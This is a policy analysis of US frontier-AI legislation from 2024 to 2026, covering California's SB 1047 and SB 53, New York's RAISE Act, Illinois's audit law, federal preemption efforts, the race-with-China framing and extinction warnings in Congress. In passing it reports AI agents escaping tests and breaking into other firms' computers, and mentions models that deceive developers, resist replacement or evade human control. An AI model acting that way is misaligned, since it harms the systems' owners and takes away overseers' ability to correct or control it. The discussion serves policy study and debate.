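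The technopanic argument is weak because it relies on examples chosen with hindsight. Warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol were correct, and nobody calls them panics. The phonograph's harmlessness is also weak evidence about a machine that might help someone make a pathogen. Thierer's point that a rule can do invisible harm is stronger, and supporters of nuclear power make the same point about the coal smoke that unbuilt reactors would have prevented. This is a reason to weigh a rule's harms carefully, but it does not settle whether the danger justifies them.

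### Newsom's veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill chose models by their cost and size. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because small, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even for basic tasks, whether or not its use involved critical decisions or sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do, and he warned against sacrificing innovation.

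The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that it makes little sense to let companies develop a dangerous system and then restrict how people use it, since nobody could enforce the restrictions. This reply is persuasive if the danger lies in what a model can do, but less so for hiring or medical decisions, where the harm depends largely on the use.

Newsom's two objections also point to different remedies. If small models can be just as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover more of them, but his complaint that large models would face strict rules even for basic tasks supports a lighter burden on those models.

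### The expert report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report at length in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators.

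The report recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. A chatbot adds almost no marginal risk by repeating a fact from a textbook, but it might add a great deal by guiding an amateur through making a new pathogen.

The group mainly recommended transparency. It pointed out that companies know the most about their own models' risks, and recalled that the tobacco industry had hidden what it knew about cancer. It recommended that developers publish their safety practices and report incidents to the government, and that users be able to report incidents voluntarily. It also favoured evaluation by independent outsiders and protection for whistleblowers who report a serious risk in good faith, even if nobody has broken a law.

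The report advised against relying on a single measure to decide which companies to regulate. It particularly cautioned against generic thresholds based on company size, because small firms can build powerful models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

### SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, autonomously committing a crime or cyberattack, or evading human control.

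| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies covered** | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | All developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Redrawn |
| **Published safety plan** | Required | Required, and the company must follow it | Kept |
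| **Report on each new model** | Statement to the Attorney General within 30 days of release | Public report by the time of release | Expanded |
| **Models used inside the company** | Safety assessment before any use beyond training and testing | Summary of any risk assessment sent to the state, normally every three months | Reporting added |
| **Ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk** | Yes | No | Dropped |
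| **Ability to shut a model down** | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| **Independent audit** | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| **Checks on large customers of computing centres** | Required | None | Dropped |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Slower and narrower |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on safety risks; general law covers others | Narrowed |
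| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Reduced |

The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the extra days. Under SB 53, a company must report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over it, only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, as several did in 2026, would probably not count as an incident if it hurt nobody and had not deceived its developer. Regulators would want to know about such warning signs before a disaster.

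SB 53 did not address either of Newsom's stated objections, because it still selects models by the amount of computation and takes no account of how people use them. It also added the kind of company-size threshold that his experts had cautioned against, which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained about in a joint letter. Newsom signed it anyway, probably because it imposed a lighter burden. The experts' report gave him a respectable basis for the compromise, but it doesn't explain why the audits were dropped, because it had favoured independent evaluation.

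SB 53 became weaker as it was revised. An earlier version, published in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required yearly audits from 2030. The committee's analysis lists the removal of this requirement among changes made to "address opposition concerns". Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. The committee's staff still took catastrophic risk seriously in the same analysis, discussing bioweapons, models that resist replacement and the 2023 statement on extinction.

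Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". On this view, the law is valuable because it stops companies from abandoning those practices when competition gets tougher. A fine of $1 million may not deter them much, since it is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. The business groups thought it excessive for a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and building evidence for later regulation. That is reasonable if legislators return to the subject, but the law doesn't require them to.

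This outcome fits poorly with the technopanic argument. SB 1047's supporters used some of the most frightening language in American technology policy, and the result was a disclosure law that a leading developer said mostly described what it already did. Thierer's allies could reply that the law is mild because people like them resisted the first bill, but they would then be conceding that legislators can resist frightening language, which makes their argument more modest than the original.

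### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. It also required an independent audit every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

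Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced much of the act's text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, and define catastrophic risk the same way.

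The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models are trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act no longer includes the audit, which *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says was "quietly stripped after months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence".

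New York kept the 72-hour deadline and gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. California had removed the equivalent power from SB 53 and left its Department of Technology to make recommendations. New York's law could therefore become stricter without another legislative vote, although a cautious office could make little use of its power.

### Illinois and the return of the audit

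Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its computation and revenue thresholds, 72-hour deadline and fines match those in New York's law. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties start a year later, including annual independent audits, which no state had previously required of frontier developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

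The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, bars a company from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but only under the security rules the company reasonably needs to protect its secrets. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with sensitive passages removed.

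Scott Wisor, whose advocacy group helped shape the Illinois bill, said that auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety framework (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A company could follow a poor plan, pass the audit and release a dangerous model. TechNet, a technology industry group, worried instead that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

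OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and only five legislators, all Republican senators, voted against it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. The company still preferred federal rules, but one of its officials told the Illinois Senate that coordinated state laws could create a "de facto national direction of travel". (The section on blocking state AI laws covers federal attempts to displace them.) The large developers were evidently willing to accept disclosure and audits, especially if every state had the same requirements, but their support does not show that they would accept a law that could stop them from releasing a model.

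Another Illinois bill, introduced in February 2026, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, 2026). Congress had similarly combined new disclosure with liability protection for nuclear power in 1957. Illinois legislators passed the bill that had no liability shield.

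### What else the legislatures passed

The other AI laws these legislatures passed offer a rough test of whether attention to catastrophic risk crowded out other AI legislation. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed "over a dozen" bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. The minimum count below includes AI-related laws from the years when California and New York debated catastrophic risk, grouped by main subject.

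| Subject | California, 2024 | California, 2025 | New York, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and digital copies of performers | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Children and users of companion chatbots | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy and the use of personal data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination by automated systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 (SB 1047 vetoed) | 1 (SB 53) | 1 (RAISE Act) |

California passed the most laws on present harms in 2024, when the debate about catastrophe was fiercest. Three were on deepfakes in elections, two of which a federal judge later struck down, and two were on AI-generated images of child abuse. The number fell in 2025, when the debate was calmer, perhaps because the 2024 laws had dealt with the most obvious gaps. Trade unions, children's groups and privacy campaigners also supported SB 53, which suggests they didn't think it was taking attention from their own causes.

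The row of zeros for discrimination is the best evidence for the opposing view. A California bill against discrimination by automated systems failed in late August 2024, just as SB 1047 passed, and a successor stalled in 2025. But businesses had strongly opposed both discrimination bills because the bills would have affected thousands of employers, landlords and lenders, while SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of AI companies. California's civil rights regulators did issue rules on automated hiring in 2025 under existing laws.

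In 2024, before its debate about catastrophic AI risk began, Illinois prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and passed laws on digital replicas and AI-generated child abuse material. In 2026 Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, introduced another bill that covered both frontier model safety and child protection on chatbots (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*). SB 315 covers only frontier model safety. That narrower scope could be a sign that catastrophic risk crowded out child protection, but legislators often split a broad bill to pass the part with the fewest opponents.

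A count like this can rule out only a strong version of crowding out, in which legislators stop legislating on the other subjects altogether. It cannot show how many laws on discrimination or privacy these states would have passed if nobody had raised catastrophic risk.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom do the overseers hear?** | Auditors, whistleblowers and a board of outside experts | Developers, safety employees, and anyone who reports an incident | Developers, and the public when the office writes rules | Developers, safety employees and the public; auditors from 2028 |
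| **What must developers disclose?** | Safety plans, audit reports and incidents, including some near misses | Safety plans, reports on new models, risks from internal use, and serious incidents | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports | Much the same as New York, plus audit reports |
| **What can the overseer stop or correct?** | Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, through the courts | False statements and broken promises, through fines; no power to block a release | Much the same, with larger fines for repeat violations and power to write rules | Much the same fines as New York |
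| **Is it independent of promoters?** | Largely; board members could have no stake in regulated companies | Largely, though the state also depends on the industry | Largely; a financial regulator is in charge | Largely; companies pay the auditors but may not have financial ties to them |
| **How much time does it take?** | Under eight months from introduction to veto | One year from the veto to the new law | Nine months from passage to the final text, then nine more before it applies | 18 months from signature to the start of audits |

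## The attempt to block state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

While California, New York and Illinois were writing their laws on catastrophic risk, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. They argued mainly that the United States was in a race with China and that state laws would slow American companies. This is the most explicit use of the race in AI policy to argue for removing oversight.

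### From Paris to a budget bill

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's order on AI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It committed the government to sustaining America's "global AI dominance" and directed officials to undo measures taken under the Biden order. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance.

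AI companies wrote to the White House in similar terms that March. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*) and said that state rules might undermine national security. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

On 8 May the Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing on "Winning the AI Race". When Ted Cruz, the chairman, announced it, he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The four witnesses were executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. At the hearing Sam Altman turned against licensing and told Cruz that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

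Three days later, House Republicans published a proposal to bar states and cities from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It exempted general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. They put it in Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", which was mostly about taxes, health care and border spending.

### Seven weeks of debate

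The moratorium was part of a budget bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority, with debate limited to 20 hours. Most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the bill on 14 May after a session of more than 26 hours, much of it about cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. No committee had held a hearing on the moratorium before that vote. A subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May, and the House passed the whole bill the next day by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted against the bill if she had, which would have defeated it.

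Budget bills may not include provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Cruz's Senate text of 5 June tied the ten-year pause to $500 million of new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. No Senate committee debated or amended the text in a public session. Floor amendments at this stage usually get two minutes of debate, and senators voted on the one to remove the pause after four in the morning on 1 July.

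Republicans were using the budget procedure for their tax cuts anyway, and supporters of the moratorium took advantage of it. Securitisation theory would predict a shortcut like this one, and fear of China may have made supporters keen to act, but that fear did not create the shortcut.

### Why the moratorium failed

The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, a margin that greatly exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to strike it once he knew he had lost, and Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed the whole budget bill. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Jim Steyer, who runs a children's advocacy group, as saying that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

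Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, changed the outcome. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice, and she had spent years on a federal bill to protect children online. Over the weekend before the vote, she and Cruz agreed on a version that would last five years and exempt some state laws on child safety and performers' rights. Cruz said Trump called it "a terrific agreement". But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought this condition could undo them. On Monday night Blackburn withdrew from the agreement and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. She told MeriTalk that the compromise could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

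Blackburn had plenty of support in her own party. Most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had written to Congress to defend their states' right to regulate. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI laws, while others disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. The Markup (2025) also reported fears about deepfakes and jobs. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity".

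AI safety groups also lobbied against the moratorium, but Republican dissenters seldom cited catastrophe as a reason for opposing it. Greene came closest when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. After the vote she commented, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now." The race argument had persuaded the President, the House and the chairman of the responsible Senate committee, but concern about harms that voters could picture and opposition from state politicians who did not want to give up power outweighed it.

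### The order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. The administration's action plan of July 2025 suggested that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. In November, Republicans in Congress were circulating new preemption language, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The Republicans hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed.

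On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he argues that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and that to win, companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He calls state laws an obstacle because they create fifty different regimes, sometimes regulate business outside the state, and may require "ideological bias" in models. The only state law the order names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

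A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the money left in the federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
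- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state ones, but only after Commerce had published its list.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when its own law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress.

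The order told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. The child safety exemption addresses the objection that had done most to defeat the moratorium. But the exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, and the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. The White House said, however, that it would leave laws protecting children and consumers alone.

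### What followed in 2026

Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Commerce list was due on 11 March. The broadband penalty and the proposed disclosure standard both depended on that list. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that in June about $20 billion of broadband money was still on hold and the official in charge promised states new guidance "this summer". Uncertainty about that much money could make a state cautious even if nobody formally withheld it.

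Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to block the Colorado law, and the Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. Proskauer, a law firm, thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) said that success in "the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation. Its legal argument was unrelated to the AI race. It claimed that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

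Colorado's legislature repealed the disputed provision before the courts settled the question. Federal action does not fully explain the repeal, because legislators had already postponed the law once and were trying to amend it before xAI sued. The FTC still cited the repealed provision as an example when it published its draft policy on 1 July, almost four months late. The FTC argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Noah Kenney, a consultant quoted in Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), called the effect "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

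Most states continued to pursue AI regulation. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois audit law, said of the President's threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." But the pressure may have changed what states chose to regulate. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer in Denver, told Stateline he expected states to focus on subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes and children's safety. If he is right, protection against discrimination will suffer most.

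Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. The White House published its legislative framework in March. The Obernolte–Trahan draft followed in June and would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would override state laws but also let the federal government stop the release of a dangerous model (see the section on extinction warnings and Congress). Unlike the moratorium, these later proposals offered federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws.

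### The case for blocking state laws

The case for a single national policy is stronger than the moratorium's history suggests. A model released online is available in all fifty states at once, and its developer can't easily make one version for California and another for Texas. The strictest state can therefore end up setting the rule for everyone, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. By Reason's count, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were under consideration when the Senate voted. A company with ten employees can't afford the lawyers it would need to follow them all, as OpenAI can.

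Delay also matters more in a close contest. If American companies are only a few months ahead, a few months of extra paperwork could erase their lead, and a California statute will not slow a laboratory in Hangzhou. The lead may be very valuable, because advanced AI can help find weaknesses in an enemy's software, interpret intelligence and plan military operations. Some strategists believe that the first country to get such systems will use them to pull further ahead. Even someone who fears losing control of AI might prefer that American companies reach the most dangerous stage first, with time to be careful.

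Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument in 2023, when he told senators that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". He still wanted some regulation, however. In June 2025 he wrote in the New York Times that the ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a national transparency standard.

The prospect of fifty regimes is a good argument for a national rule, but the moratorium would have removed state rules without supplying one. When federal law displaced state rules on radiation safety, a federal agency was at least licensing reactors. The patchwork is also less of a problem for frontier models than the number of bills implies, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois are now similar.

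### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts that AI raises security problems but asks whether deregulation would solve them. He calls the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

Abiri argues that a burst of speed does not produce a durable lead. His main evidence is Stanford University's AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The American lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity and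 attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri explains that ideas spread through open models and researchers who change jobs, while the cost of matching an older model keeps falling.

The percentages are less meaningful than they look. Chatbot Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters. If *d* is that difference, the stronger model should win this share of votes:

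1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

With ratings of about 1,300, a 9.3% lead is roughly 120 points, so the American model would win about 67% of the time. A 1.7% lead is about 22 points, so it would win about 53% of the time. The gap did narrow dramatically, but "nine to two percent" describes it poorly, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would make both percentage leads much smaller without changing the predicted win rates.

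Later events only partly support Abiri. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, Chinese models would have caught up by about May 2025. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American models, and American companies had stronger ones they had not released. Abiri is right that the lead is a matter of months, but it has lasted because American companies keep renewing it. Such a lead could still be valuable, particularly if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

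Abiri argues that good rules can speed companies up, in reply to the claim that regulation slows developers enough to matter. IBM reported that adopting standards for tracking the origin of data cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%. Britain's financial regulator reduced the time to authorisation by 40% with a "sandbox" in which firms test products under supervision. The median American drug review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress funded the reviewers and set deadlines.

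This is the weakest part of Abiri's article. IBM was reporting on its own practices, and a sandbox works partly by relaxing the usual rules. The drug figures compare fast review with slow review, while the opponents of AI regulation want no review at all. He also cites a survey in which investors asked for regulatory clarity, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing American banking reforms that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

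His best examples involve shared rules with a predictable timetable, which fifty legislatures acting separately are unlikely to produce. These examples are therefore good evidence against having no rules, but also some evidence for a national standard. A better reply to the moratorium's supporters would have been to measure how much delay particular state laws cause. A disclosure law like California's probably causes little delay.

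Abiri disputes the assumption that winning the AI race would bring a net gain in security. In Abiri's account, deregulation would soon make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier, later put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually encourage companies to release systems nobody can control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) share the last concern. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they argue that racing could end with a rival overtaking the United States, a war, or humanity losing control of AI. They add that leaders who see the balance of power shifting may be quick to attack in a crisis.

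Abiri's first argument weakens his third. If dangerous abilities spread between countries within months, American rules alone cannot keep them from the world for long. A short lead may still be useful for defence, since a company with the best model for finding software flaws could help repair them before attackers get a similar model. That would be a reason to combine a lead with careful release, which requires some rules. The choice is therefore less one-sided than Abiri suggests, though this does not support ten years without state laws.

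### Who is racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had warned about race rhetoric in 2018. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he went further, arguing that people and organisations associated with the United States had largely built the story of a race to decisive AI, and that there was little evidence that China was racing. Such rhetoric is easy to find in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

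One reply is that Chinese leaders also talk about competition. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. Abiri thinks a similar logic has weakened Chinese regulation, though he admits that outsiders must infer the government's intentions from its public statements. Among Chinese companies, DeepSeek's founder says AGI is the goal, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of building superintelligence.

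Most of this is compatible with a narrower version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. Wanting better chips and more AI in factories is different from racing as a nation to build superintelligence, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues found that China did not yet appear "bent on racing" to it. They worry that American policy based on the assumption of a race could provoke one. However, the origin of the story about a race does not determine whether it is true, and an American official might reasonably prepare for a rival who could change course quickly and in secret.

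The evidence is clearer against the simpler claim that Chinese developers work without rules. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that the review delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months. Later reviews often took weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Much of this regulation is censorship, which no American state should copy, and the rules do not cover systems that aren't offered to the public. The final rules were also milder than the draft, partly because Beijing wanted its industry to grow. But China was requiring approval before public release while Americans were citing Chinese competition as a reason not to.

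### Chips, where the race brought licences

Race framing can also tighten control. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it extended the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to export a chip above certain performance thresholds, and the department can refuse. No government body in the United States has had comparable power over American companies' release of AI models at home. The same fear of China thus helped produce strict licensing for chip exports, which slows Chinese developers, and a campaign against much milder rules that would slow American ones.

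People disagree about whether the controls work. DeepSeek trained a celebrated model on H800 chips, a weaker type that Nvidia designed for China under the first restrictions. Abiri takes this as evidence that shortages force engineers to become more efficient. Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese companies would be further ahead with better chips. That claim is hard to test but plausible, given how much those companies want the chips.

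The race frame does not settle even the debate over chip export controls. Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while supporters of the controls say that such sales arm a rival. On 8 December 2025 Trump sided with Nvidia and said the company could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Three days later he signed the order against state AI laws, arguing that America had to win the race.

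| | Moratorium, 2025 (struck out) | Order of December 2025 | US chip export controls | China's rules on generative AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom do the overseers hear?** | Company executives at the Senate hearing; governors and parents mostly by letter | White House advisers and federal agencies; the public could comment on the FTC's draft | Mainly chip makers and security officials | Companies and the public, through comments on a draft |
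| **What must developers disclose?** | Nothing new; states could not have enforced most AI disclosure laws | Nothing new; a federal standard might displace state ones | Exporters must tell the government what they are selling and to whom | Algorithm details and security assessments, to the government |
| **What can the overseer stop or correct?** | Nothing new; it would have stopped the states | Nothing at a company; the government can sue states and may withhold some grants | Exports of advanced chips, by refusing a licence | Public release of a service |
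| **Is it independent of promoters?** | It created no overseer | No; the order's stated aim is American dominance in AI | Partly; the Commerce Department also promotes American business | No; the government both promotes and polices AI |
| **How much time does it take?** | Seven weeks from publication to defeat | Deadlines of 30 to 90 days for most tasks; the FTC missed its own by almost four months | Repeated revision since October 2022 | Three months from draft to final rules; reviews lasting from weeks to about six months |

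## Extinction warnings and Congress in autumn 2026

The Republicans who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws seldom mentioned catastrophe, but in September 2026 members of both parties began talking about extinction. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

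Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Solender reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity in the company by leaving. The best-known warnings at the time of the Senate's 2023 hearings, by contrast, had come from company heads with products to sell. Two Anthropic employees backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen within a few years. Bloomberg's *AI could kill us all* (2026) described Coxon's post as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry.

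By 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would last until after the midterm elections.

### The resistance

President Trump responded on Truth Social on 14 September. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry's fears were overstated and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. (The section on blocking state AI laws sets out the case for that argument.) But a moratorium was the most drastic proposal, and few of the bills before Congress would have imposed one. Johnson's objection to it was no reason for the House not to vote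 on testing or disclosure.

Other Republicans suspected a commercial motive. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance, according to Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026). Rick Scott, a former governor of Florida, said businesses used to ask him for regulation all the time, and that it meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later.

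These suspicions are hard to apply to Coxon, because he had just given up his stake in Anthropic. They are more plausible about the companies, but Trump and Cruz disagreed about what the companies stood to gain. In the same post in which he called the danger a hoax, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and regulation with that effect could hardly protect their dominance.

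Republican Senator Thom Tillis disagreed with the President and rejected the word "hoax", Roll Call reported, but he thought the industry should regulate itself first and Congress could then turn some of the industry's rules into law. Several Republican senators said they did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

### What the bills would let the government do

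Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four co-sponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill had been the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from only seven weeks earlier.

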